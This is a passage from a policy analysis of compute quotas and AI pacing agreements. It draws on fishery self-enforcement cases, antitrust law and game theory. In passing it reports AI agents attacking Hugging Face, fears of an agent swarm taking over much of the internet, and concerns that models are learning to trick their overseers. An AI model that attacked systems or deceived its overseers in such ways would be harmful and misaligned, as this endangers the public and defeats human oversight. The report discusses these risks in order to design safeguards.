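CME planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator of such markets, had to review the contracts first. 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) reports that the CFTC extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November. 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, a Taiwanese report based on the Financial Times, gives a delay of at least 60 days, with trading no earlier than 2027. By late October, the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its request for comments, and exchanges were still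 preparing to launch, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026).

CME's rivals are working on similar products. Chmiel (2026), in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*, names Intercontinental Exchange and Architect, which would use different price benchmarks. Accounts conflict on whether Kalshi, a prediction market, already has such a product. The Taiwanese report says Kalshi had announced plans for a contract, while Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reports that CME's Duffy complained that Kalshi already offered something similar.

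One set of futures does appear to have launched in Europe. On 3 December, Compute Desk (2026) announced that contracts based on its rental indexes for four Nvidia chips were available on a venue regulated in Cyprus. Only professional traders admitted as members can use them. Compute Desk sells the indexes, and its announcement gives no trading volumes, so the announcement doesn't show that anyone has traded much.

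The CFTC's concerns apply even more strongly to permits. Companies mostly negotiate GPU rents in private, and the CFTC worries that a large supplier or customer could move the benchmark. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026) adds that the market has few standard, interchangeable products. Permits would be identical, but they would have far fewer traders than GPU rentals do. A regulator that used the permit price to set penalties or adjust the cap would need to see the full terms of every trade, including any side deal on chips or cloud services that made the reported price differ from the real one.

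## Letting groups of holders police their own members

In some fisheries, quota holders do part of the enforcement themselves. They sign contracts with one another, compare catches and punish members who break the rules. AI developers who agreed to slow down would probably have to police one another with less help from the state than fishermen get.

### Ostrom's conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied farmers, herders and fishermen who managed a shared resource without splitting it into private property or handing it to the government. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight conditions that the longest-lasting arrangements tended to meet. Four of them matter most for a quota:

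- **Clear boundaries.** Everyone knows who may use the resource and what it includes.
- **Mutual monitoring.** The people who check on use are users themselves, or answer to the users.
- **Graduated sanctions.** A first or minor offence brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious offences bring larger ones.
- **Outside recognition.** The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.

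The others are that the rules suit local conditions, users can help change them, members have a cheap way to settle disputes, and large systems consist of small groups working inside bigger ones.

Mercatus Center's *Elinor Ostrom on the High Seas* gives the example of Maine's lobstermen, who form "harbor gangs" with their own rules. A lobsterman who sets traps in another gang's territory may first find a warning knot on his buoy. If he ignores it, somebody may cut his traps loose. Monitoring takes almost no extra effort, because the lobstermen are on the water every day and can recognise each other's buoys.

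Self-government in this sense can still involve the state. Southern California's sea urchin divers worked out their own catch limits after the urchin population fell by 75%, but the state licensed the divers and controlled the waters. Ostrom worked mostly with small, close communities, and her conditions describe groups that survived, so they are better evidence of what successful groups have in common than of what would make a new group succeed.

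### Carlos Rafael and Sector IX

New England's groundfish sectors seem to meet most of these conditions on paper. Federal rules, as quoted in the Federal Register, define a sector as a group of permit holders who have "voluntarily entered into a contract" and accepted limits on their fishing. Each sector receives a yearly quota for each stock, which its members divide among themselves. The whole commercial fishery brings in only about $40 million a year, according to the Federal Register's *Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act Provisions* (2026), so it can't afford expensive monitoring.

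Sectors have to enforce their own quotas. Sector IX's plan required its manager to investigate any apparent breach and send the regulator, NOAA, a weekly report of compliance problems. The manager could refer a member to an enforcement committee or order a boat to stop fishing. Penalties ranged from a written warning to expulsion. If the sector exceeded its quota, NOAA would deduct the excess from the next year's quota.

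Carlos Rafael was the sector's president and its dominant member. He owned a fishing fleet in New Bedford, Massachusetts, and Carlos Seafood, the dealer that bought its catch. NOAA normally compares the skipper's report with the buyer's, but Rafael controlled both. Between 2012 and 2015 he falsified records of the species and weight of fish landed by 13 of his boats. Prosecutors put the total at about 783,000 pounds, or 355 tonnes. Much of it was cod and other fish with tight quotas, which he recorded as haddock or another species with quota to spare.

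Rafael was the sector's president, and his daughter was its manager from 2011, so anyone following the plan would have had to take a complaint about him to her. Federal agents, rather than the sector, uncovered the fraud. Rafael described it to them in 2015 while they were posing as criminals interested in buying his business.

Rafael pleaded guilty on 30 March 2017. NOAA described the sector's response in the Federal Register's *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Fisheries of the Northeastern United States; Northeast Multispecies Fishery* (2017). By 30 May, the sector had removed Rafael as president, replaced all but one of its directors and stopped its boats from using Carlos Seafood as their main buyer. The new board then met every month. But when NOAA met the sector's members on 26 October, the sector had taken no further steps. It had reported no investigation of the captains, imposed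 no fines or stop-fishing orders, and given NOAA no estimate of how much it had caught beyond its quota.

NOAA never established what the sector's other members knew before the case became public. But after the guilty plea, they all knew that the sector's president had falsified catches for years, and they still didn't use the powers their own plan gave them.

In September, a judge sentenced Rafael to 46 months in prison, a $200,000 fine and $108,929 in restitution. In October, the judge ordered him to forfeit his interests in four boats and their permits. The fine and restitution together equal about 39 cents per misreported pound. The New England Fishery Management Council (2017), which helps set the region's fishing rules, had meanwhile asked NOAA to enforce the sector's plan because the sector wasn't doing so.

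NOAA withdrew its approval of the plan on 20 November, and NOAA Fisheries told any of the sector's boats on a groundfish trip to return to port. The sector had 60 permits and had expected 22 of them to be used to fish for groundfish. Its boats could no longer fish for groundfish, and none could join another sector until the next fishing year. The sector kept its quota but couldn't trade it.

Hidden catch had also inflated the sector's later quotas. A sector that catches 130 tonnes on a quota of 100 should have its next quota cut to 70, but if nobody notices the extra 30 tonnes, it gets another 100. NOAA therefore suspected that the sector had already caught more in 2017 than an accurate quota would have allowed.

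In July 2018 NOAA let the sector lease its quota to others, but not fish it. Rafael agreed in a 2019 civil settlement to pay about $3 million more and leave commercial fishing permanently. Since 2023, NOAA has aimed to monitor every groundfish trip by sector boats, with at-sea monitors or cameras, as long as federal money covers the cost. The main remedy for this failure of self-enforcement has been more government monitoring.

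### Why members may hide a breach

Punishing the whole group for one member's cheating gives the other members a reason to prevent it, but also a reason to keep quiet once it has happened. Suppose the five developers in the running example formed a sector, and the regulator took back five permits from the group for each one that any member hid. Each member would lose permits in proportion to its quota.

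Birch then learns that Alder has hidden 24 million hours of research. If Birch reports it, the group loses 120 permits, and Birch's 30% share of that loss is 36 permits, worth $36 million. If Birch says nothing and the regulator has a one-in-five chance of finding out, Birch's expected loss is $7.2 million, which is $28.8 million less than if it reports Alder.

Sector IX failed to account for its hidden catch, which fits this pattern, although NOAA mostly blamed the sector's lack of oversight and one member's dominance. A regulator could take permits from the offender first and spare any member that reported the breach. Antitrust authorities already break up cartels in a similar way, by giving leniency to the first member that confesses.

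### The Alaska pollock cooperatives

The Bering Sea pollock fishery has a much better record. In 1998 Congress decided which boats could take part and divided the catch among the fleets. The owners of the factory trawlers, which process fish at sea, formed a cooperative and divided their fleet's share by private contract. A company that exceeded its share would owe the others money. Boats that delivered to plants on shore soon formed cooperatives too, and the race for fish ended.

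The cooperatives hire a private company, Sea State, to collect catch data and share it with members during the season, so each company can see what its competitors are catching. The cooperatives' reports have generally shown members staying within their shares. But much of the data comes from monitoring that the government requires. Each factory trawler has to carry two observers and weigh its catch on approved scales, so the companies don't have to trust each other to report their catches accurately.

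The results for salmon are more mixed. Pollock nets also catch salmon, which the crews can't sell. Starting in the early 2000s, the cooperatives barred boats with the worst salmon records, for short periods, from areas with a lot of salmon. A boat that broke the ban faced a fine of $10,000 for a first violation in a year, rising to $20,000 for a third. But the agreement didn't cap the number of salmon boats could catch, and in 2007 the fleet caught about 122,000 Chinook, its highest total on record.

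The cooperatives could enforce the rules they had chosen, but the government had to impose a stricter one. In 2011 the regulator introduced a limit of 60,000 Chinook a year and put an observer on every boat. The catch stayed below 35,000 a year for the next decade, although there were probably also fewer Chinook to catch. Chum salmon had no comparable limit, and the fleet caught about 546,000 of them in 2021.

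### New Zealand's quota-owner companies

In New Zealand, the owners of quota in a fishery can form a company to manage it together. They usually hold shares in proportion to their quota and pay a levy for research.

The oyster fishery at Bluff, in the far south, is one of the successes. After a parasite killed much of the stock around 2000, the quota owners agreed to harvest about half of what their quota allowed, and did so for years. New Zealanders call this "shelving" quota. Owners can transfer the quota they don't plan to use to an account that no boat may fish against. The government's ordinary landing checks then enforce the lower limit, so owners don't have to monitor each other. Compute permits could work the same way. If each of the five developers put a tenth of its permits in a shared account, the regulator would see at once if any of them used more than the remaining 900 permits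 allowed.

The Challenger Scallop Enhancement Company did less well in the end. Scallop quota owners at the top of the South Island set it up in 1994. It released young scallops onto the seabed, moved fishing between areas and held its members to annual plans by contract. For years it was a favourite example of self-government. Scallop numbers then fell sharply, and the government closed the fishery in 2017. Sediment from the land, disease and damage from dredging may all have contributed. There is little sign that cheating by members caused the collapse, so the case mainly shows that a group can lose its resource even when its members follow the rules.

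### What separates the cases

| Group | Who supplied the catch records | How members could punish a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector IX | Mostly Rafael, as boat owner and buyer | Warnings, fines, stop orders, expulsion | Four years of false reports and no real response |
| Alaska pollock cooperatives | Mostly federally required observers and scales | Contract payments and fines | Members kept to their shares, but salmon needed an official limit |
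| Bluff oyster company | Boats and buyers, under state rules | Shelved quota was out of reach | Members harvested about half their quota |
| Challenger scallop company | Boats and buyers, under state rules | Contracts | Orderly fishing, but the stock collapsed |

Sector IX's written penalties were at least as good as the others'. It was weak because one member controlled the catch records, the top job and, through his family, the investigations. A handful of large companies ran the factory-trawler cooperative, so having few members or large ones wasn't a problem in itself.

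In every case, the state also decided who could fish, set the total catch, kept or required the basic records, and provided courts that could enforce the contracts. These are only four groups in very different fisheries, but the better ones show that members can build on state monitoring, and none shows that they can replace it.

### The conditions applied to AI developers

There are few frontier developers, and they all have a lot at stake, which should make an agreement easier to reach. Their boundaries are less clear than a fishery's because developers can rent chips and do research through another company's models. They would also have trouble monitoring each other. Lobstermen can see where their neighbours' buoys are, but Birch can't see into Alder's data centre, and Alder would be unlikely to let it read the logs.

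A company like Sea State could solve part of this problem. It could collect each developer's audited records, keep the details private and tell the other members only how many permits each had used. But if Alder used 30 of its 400 permits one month and 80 the next, rivals might still guess that it had begun a large training run. Publishing the totals three months late would reduce this risk, but it would also give a developer that cheated three more months before the other members could notice.

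One advantage of rivalry is that competitors are unlikely to protect each other the way Sector IX's members did. If the regulator punished only the offender, Birch would gladly expose Alder, and might even accuse it too readily. The group could discourage false accusations by making the accuser pay for an inspection that found nothing.

Choosing a voting rule would be difficult too. If votes followed quota, Alder and Cedar would have 55% between them and could block any investigation of themselves. If each developer had one vote, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm could outvote the two companies that hold 70% of the permits. Under either rule, an outside panel would probably be safer than a committee of members. The group would also need something it could take from an offender. It could take permits if the government issued them, but under a purely private agreement, expulsion might just free the offender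 from the limit.

### Amodei's pacing plan

The most prominent proposal for developers to restrain themselves together is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September 2026. Amodei argued for slowing down because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk by spending an extra year or two on safety before AI reached critical levels of capability.

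His plan has three steps, which needn't happen in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
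3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as both sides can verify them.

A compute quota could be part of the second step. Holland & Knight lists the amount of training compute among the things he suggested companies might agree to limit. Evaluators would provide the monitoring that Ostrom's conditions require, but they could not fine anyone.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither response fully endorsed the plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back what they developed.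 Doing so would not help with a research quota, which limits the research itself.

Employees have also pressured the companies, including through an open letter. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, some fear that the newest models are becoming too powerful to control and are learning to trick the people who oversee them. A letter from staff doesn't bind their employer, but staff willing to sign one may also be willing to tell an evaluator about a mislabelled project.

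On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says it includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord gives the companies outside recognition, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it does not give them the legal backing that fishing cooperatives have.

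### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic has gone furthest with the first step. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits.

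Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom so far. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

The ban on customer data would leave a serious gap in a compute quota, since research could pass as customer work. Anthropic also gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish. An evaluator might be able to check a quota privately under these terms, but Anthropic would have to change its position to publish the kind of breakdown Dean and Larsen want.

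A November study by METR shows that redactions can hide important evidence. METR began the study before the pacing plan, so it wasn't part of the embedded evaluators' work. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative.

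Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show rivals how to go faster. This reasonable concern would come up in any group of developers. Unlike Alaska's pollock companies, which can see each other's catches, Anthropic's rivals would have to trust METR.

Holders would also have to trust each other's choice of evaluator. Developers choose their own evaluators, as factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors when many audits there were false. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that the evaluator METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. A foundation grant is a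 less direct financial tie than a client's fee, but a rival might still ask for a different evaluator.

The same article says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says instead that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for such work. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, the payments would be about $200 million a year, which is small for a company with revenue of around $70 billion. The money would matter much more to Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation or what evaluators should be allowed to see.

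In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls the evaluators an excellent commitment but thinks the access has fallen short of the original promise, largely because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He doesn't think this requires bad intentions on their part.

### Why an agreement could be illegal

The plan's second step, a limit on research, raises an antitrust problem because it would be an agreement between competitors. A company can take the first step, admitting evaluators, on its own.

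The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements as illegal without considering their possible benefits, including price fixing and agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output. Courts judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The outcome for a pacing agreement would probably depend on which approach the court took. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument would save an agreement that a court considered a plain restriction of output.

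An association of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because antitrust law assumes that competition is good and doesn't let an industry decide otherwise.

Developers have limited protection from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research projects by the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. Developers could use it to do safety research together. But it generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict what members research outside the project, as a cap on capabilities research would.

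Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers who share safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law, so they would need a government or private body as an intermediary. He proposes private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, that would certify developers who chose to join. In return, developers would be protected from lawsuits over misuse by their customers. NOAA's approval of sectors is similar, and the case of Sector IX suggests that the government must be ready to withdraw approval. Amodei has since opposed any weakening of liability, so he might not accept this protection.

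Fisheries offer a more useful precedent for the quota itself. In 1997, companies that caught Pacific whiting asked the US Justice Department whether they could divide their share of the catch by contract. The department said it didn't intend to challenge them. The government had already set the total catch, so dividing it wouldn't reduce output. Ending the race to catch fish could also let the companies get more food from each one.

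The same reasoning would favour developers who divided a cap that the government set, but it would not protect developers who chose the cap themselves or who followed Bluff's example and agreed to leave some of their permits unused. A quota scheme that Congress authorised would therefore face much less legal risk than an industry pact with the same limits.

### The cartel objection

Some critics think the legal problem is a good reason to reject the plan. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The American Conservative argues that pacing would let Anthropic and its largest rivals cut research spending without fear that a more ambitious competitor would overtake them, while new companies struggled with the cost of regulation. It also compares the evaluators' role to that of a rule American railways once lobbied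 for, which made them publish their rates and so kept any railway from secretly undercutting the others.

The railway comparison is a good one, because much of what makes a safety agreement work would also make a cartel work. Both need to define who belongs, detect cheating and punish it. To judge whether an agreement serves the public, a regulator therefore has to look at what the agreement limits rather than only at how it is enforced.

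A classic cartel sells less to charge more. A cap on capabilities research could have the opposite effect for a while, because the chips it freed could serve customers. If Dean and Larsen's sample company cut research from 64% of its compute to 15% and moved the difference to customers, their share would rise from 19% to 68%, or about 3.6 times as much, and prices would probably fall. A cap on all compute, or on inference, would be much closer to a cartel.

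Customers would still have to wait longer for better models, and existing companies would be safer from being overtaken. Auctioning the permits would at least let newcomers bid and give the public some of the gain. Amodei's main reply is that he wants regulation, which would also bind companies that don't want to cooperate. He has asked for only a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. But a government can write rules that suit the largest companies, so his reply helps only if someone other than those companies sets the limits.

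Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with much of Amodei's diagnosis, including that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he objects to leaving the decision to the head of a company that is winning the race. In Sector IX, the most powerful member was similarly in charge of enforcement.

### Whether the leaders need permission

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, raised almost the opposite objection. In a post quoted by Townhall (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down. He argued that their companies have a duopoly at the frontier, that they say their lead is growing, and that they already have commercial reasons to be careful because they would be liable for serious damage their products caused. In his view, they need neither an antitrust waiver nor new regulation.

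He is right that each company can slow down on its own, and Anthropic has since done so. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had forced the decision. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research into better models.

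But Sacks also suggested that the two companies could agree not to build superintelligence. Antitrust lawyers warn about such agreements, although each company can legally decide to wait on its own. He can't consistently suggest a deal and dismiss the companies' worry that the law might forbid it.

The two sides also disagree about how large the lead is. Sacks says it is wide and growing, in which case the leaders would lose little by waiting. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a company that waited alone for three months could lose its place. Anthropic's November study with METR suggests that the company was speeding up before these measures, but it doesn't show how far ahead the company was.

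Amodei and Sacks also differ on liability. Amodei wants to keep it but doesn't think it is enough to ensure safety, and he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The choices of his company, Anthropic, support him. The law he outlined might require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, but Anthropic, acting alone, chose 14 days.

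## Keeping holders in when rivals can race ahead

A company can want a strict limit for everyone but follow a looser one when acting alone, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. Owners of fishing quota are in much the same position, which casts doubt on the idea that ownership makes them guard the limit.

### What an owner loses by cheating

A company that owns 5% of a fishery's quota and secretly lands one tonne too many keeps the whole tonne. If its crew had left those fish in the sea, they would have become 1.2 tonnes by next year, and the regulator could have raised the cap by that much. The company's 5% share of the increase would have been 0.06 tonnes. Discounted at 10% for the year's wait, that is worth about 0.055 tonnes today, so the company makes a net gain of about 0.945 tonnes by cheating.

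More generally, the owner's loss on each hidden tonne is

s × G / (1 + r)

where s is the owner's share of the quota, G is what the tonne would have grown into and r is the discount rate. With these numbers, the loss doesn't reach a full tonne until the owner has about 92% of the quota. An owner with 40%, like Alder, would lose 0.44 tonnes and still gain by cheating.

The same arithmetic gives owners a good reason to support a lower cap. Suppose the regulator proposes leaving an extra 1,000 tonnes in the sea this year. The 5% owner gives up 50 tonnes now and gets 60 next year, worth about 54.5 today. The owner gains about 4.5 tonnes because everyone else holds back too. The Bluff oyster owners, who agreed to leave half their quota unused, fit this pattern well.

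Ownership gives a company a reason to vote for a tight limit, but very little reason to obey it when nobody is watching. Owning 5% of the fishery reduces the fine needed to deter cheating by only about 5%. A lasting share also gives the regulator something to take away, but that matters only if the owner is caught.

The loss is even smaller for compute, because unused chip-hours don't produce more chip-hours. Hidden research lowers the price of permits, but Alder uses its own permits, so the lower price costs it nothing until it sells some.

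### Do quotas protect fish?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* ("Catch shares" is the American term for ITQs and similar systems.) They used catch records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had adopted some form of ITQ by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch up to then. By that measure, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003, and ITQ fisheries were about half as likely to have collapsed as the others.

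ITQ fisheries might have been healthier to begin with, and most were in a few places, such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. Costello and colleagues therefore matched them with similar fisheries in the same ecosystem, or with fisheries for related species. Matching reduced the gap in the proportion of collapsed fisheries from 13.7 percentage points in their first regression to about 7. In fisheries without ITQs, the proportion that had collapsed rose by about 0.54 percentage points a year. Each further year under an ITQ lowered the chance of collapse by 0.37 to 0.54 points, which roughly cancelled that rise. In a simulation where every fishery had switched to ITQs in 1970, only 9% had collapsed by 2003.

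These results rest on few collapses. If about 27% of the 121 fisheries would have collapsed without ITQs and about half that number did, the difference is around 16 fisheries. Catch size is also a crude measure of collapse, since it can fall because the fish have gone or because a regulator has cut the cap. Costello and colleagues would have preferred stock sizes, but nobody had a worldwide database of them.

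Later studies that did use stock sizes found less benefit. *Thirty Years Later* (Chu, 2009) looked at 20 stocks after ITQs were introduced and found that 12 had improved and 8 had kept declining. *Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?* (Melnychuk et al., 2012) compared 345 stocks around the world and found that catches stayed closer to the quota under catch shares, but found no sign that the fish became more numerous.

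### Do quotas slow the race?

The evidence here is firmer. *Slowing the race to fish*, by Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, describes their 2017 study of 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares, including Pacific halibut and Gulf of Mexico red snapper. They matched each one with a similar fishery that had not adopted catch shares, and compared how the catch was spread over the season. On average the race slowed, but some fisheries showed no change, often because older rules had already lengthened their seasons.

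The season got shorter in a few fisheries, mostly those for lower-value species in places where boats catch several kinds of fish. Crews there may have caught the cheap fish quickly to leave more time for the valuable ones. The study also left out fisheries without monthly catch data, such as Alaskan crab. Writing for Sea Grant, an American marine research programme, one of the researchers noted that critics also accuse catch shares of concentrating quota in corporate hands and doing nothing for fish stocks, neither of which can be tested by studying season length.

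The fishing example also has limited relevance to AI. A skipper with a secure quota of 50 tonnes can catch the fish in March or in November. Alder's 400 permits would secure its compute but not first place, so it would still want to use them as quickly as possible.

### The cap, the checks and the share

Governments usually introduce a scientific cap, landing records and penalties at about the same time as an ITQ. Costello and colleagues compared fisheries under that package with all others, including those with no cap. Even their test of each fishery against its own past can't show which part of the package caused the effect.

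Melnychuk and colleagues come closer, because they separated three kinds of management. Boats were overfishing 41% of the stocks under limits on effort, such as days at sea. The figure was 13% under a cap on the whole fleet's catch and 9% where fishermen also held individual shares. The cap is associated with 28 points of the 32-point difference between the first group and the last, and the shares with only 4. Overfishing varied even more between regions than between types of management, so the exact split deserves little weight, but the cap seems to matter much more than whether fishermen hold shares of it.

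The contrast between Carlos Rafael, who owned his permits, and British Columbia's halibut skippers, who mostly leased quota but fished under cameras, also suggests that compliance depends more on monitoring than on ownership. These are only two fisheries, and a supporter of ownership could reply that owners agree to pay for cameras because their quota is valuable. That is probably true and a fair argument for lasting shares. But lasting shares would only help get monitoring adopted, and a compute scheme would still need the monitoring itself.

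### What restraint earns a developer

Suppose, to use invented figures, that hidden research would earn Alder an extra $1 billion by putting it ahead of its rivals, but would raise the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected harm is $10 billion, ten times the gain. But if Alder's owners and staff would bear only 1% of the damage, their share of the expected harm is $100 million, a tenth of the gain. If Alder held back, it would give up the lead to a rival, while most of the safety benefit would go to people outside the company.

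A lead may also last, since a developer can use a better model to help build the next one. But rivals can copy a good deal once a model is public, so the lead should be worth less than the leader hopes.

If courts made Alder pay for all the damage it caused, hiding the research would cost it $10 billion on average, and that liability would deter it. But Alder can't pay more than its assets allow, as with fines. If it is worth $500 billion, its average loss is at most 0.1% of that, or $500 million, so hiding the research would still be profitable. Liability works much better for ordinary accidents, which a large company could afford to pay for. It also works only if someone traces the harm to the hidden research.

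Reputation matters too, particularly with staff. According to the AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the July open letter in favour of pacing. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, and a developer that broke an agreement many of them wanted might lose some of them to a rival. But they would first have to find out about the breach, so this deterrent depends on monitoring, as fines do.

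Fear of an accident that damages the whole industry is a better reason for restraint, because it applies even if nobody is watching. Leicht argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that the worst outcome for an optimist about technology is a crackdown close to nationalisation. He thinks politicians with no better plan might shut down a lab or two or ban new models. If a crackdown would wipe out Alder's $500 billion, Alder should hold back whenever the hidden research raises the chance of one by more than 0.2 percentage points. Alder would bear all of that loss itself, so the argument doesn't weaken as the number of developers grows.

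After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because an accident at any of them could have closed them all. Rees (1994) called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. However, the operators mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they didn't lose customers by being careful, and a federal regulator could shut down a plant that ignored the inspectors. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers. Alder may also believe that its own research is safer than Birch's and that Birch will go ahead anyway, in which case holding back would hardly reduce the danger.

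### When a promise to retaliate is enough

Developers will also deal with one another again next year, so a company that expects its rivals to retaliate may keep to a limit it would otherwise break. Game theorists have a standard way to work out when the expectation of retaliation is enough to keep a company within its limit.

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, decide every quarter whether to keep to a limit. Each gets a payoff of R if both keep to it and P if both race. If one cheats while the other keeps to the limit, the cheat gets T. Each keeps to the limit until it discovers the other has cheated, and then races permanently. Let δ be the weight a developer puts on next quarter's payoff compared with this quarter's, and n the number of quarters before the other side notices the cheating.

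Keeping to the limit for ever is worth

R/(1 − δ)

Cheating earns T for n quarters and P after that, which is worth

T(1 − δ^n)/(1 − δ) + Pδ^n/(1 − δ)

The first is at least as large as the second when

δ^n ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The table shows how high δ has to be when R is 3 and P is 1.

| Quarters before detection | Cheating pays 5 | Cheating pays 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
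| 4 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

If Alder only discounts the future at 10% a year, its δ is about 0.976 a quarter, which is high enough for every case in the table, though only just for the last. But δ also depends on how likely a next round is. If Alder thinks there is a 10% chance each quarter that somebody wins the race for good, its δ falls to about 0.88. The agreement then survives when cheating yields 5, as long as Birch would notice within five quarters, but fails when cheating yields 20, even if Birch would notice after one.

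The formula also overstates how stable the agreement is, because it assumes that a cheat loses its advantage on the day it is discovered. Suppose the cheat keeps earning L after discovery, which is more than P because it has a better model than the company it deceived. L then replaces P in the formula. With T at 5 and R at 3, an L of 2 raises the necessary δ from 0.50 to 0.67 for detection after one quarter. If L reaches 3, the cheat earns as much after discovery as it would have by staying honest, so retaliation can't deter it however much it cares about the future.

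Retaliation has other drawbacks. Racing hurts Birch as well as Alder, so if Birch thinks racing is dangerous, Alder may doubt that Birch would retaliate. If auditors wrongly accuse a developer in 5% of quarters, the agreement is also more likely than not to collapse within three and a half years, even if nobody cheats. The developers could agree to suspend the limit for only a quarter or two after a breach, which would make mistakes less damaging but would also deter less. A fine from a regulator avoids most of these problems, since nobody has to race to punish a breach.

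All of these payoffs are made up, and nobody knows what T is for a frontier developer. The formula is mainly useful for showing that an agreement needs quick detection and a gain from cheating that is both modest and temporary. Of these, better audits can provide only quick detection.

### The mackerel dispute

Governments that share a fish stock face the same choice every year, with no regulator above them. Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic swim through the waters of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and Greenland, and through international waters where Russia also fishes. A scientific body, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), advises on a total catch. The governments have often agreed on a total but not on how to share it, so each has set its own quota. World Fishing reports that ICES found this had led to catches averaging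 39% above its advice since 2010.

| Year | ICES advice (tonnes) | Agreed total (tonnes) | Who agreed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 576,958 | 576,958 | All six coastal parties |
| 2026 | 174,357 | 299,010 | The UK, Norway, the Faroes and Iceland |
| 2027 | 352,938 | 352,938 | All six, but without shares |

The 2025 total, listed in the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*, followed the advice exactly. But in September that year, ICES (2025) expected boats to catch 755,143 tonnes, 31% more than that total. It estimated the spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes, below the danger line of 3.07 million listed in the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Mackerel Scomber scombrus*. That line marks the smallest stock that has reliably produced plenty of young fish. ICES then advised a cut of about 70% for 2026.

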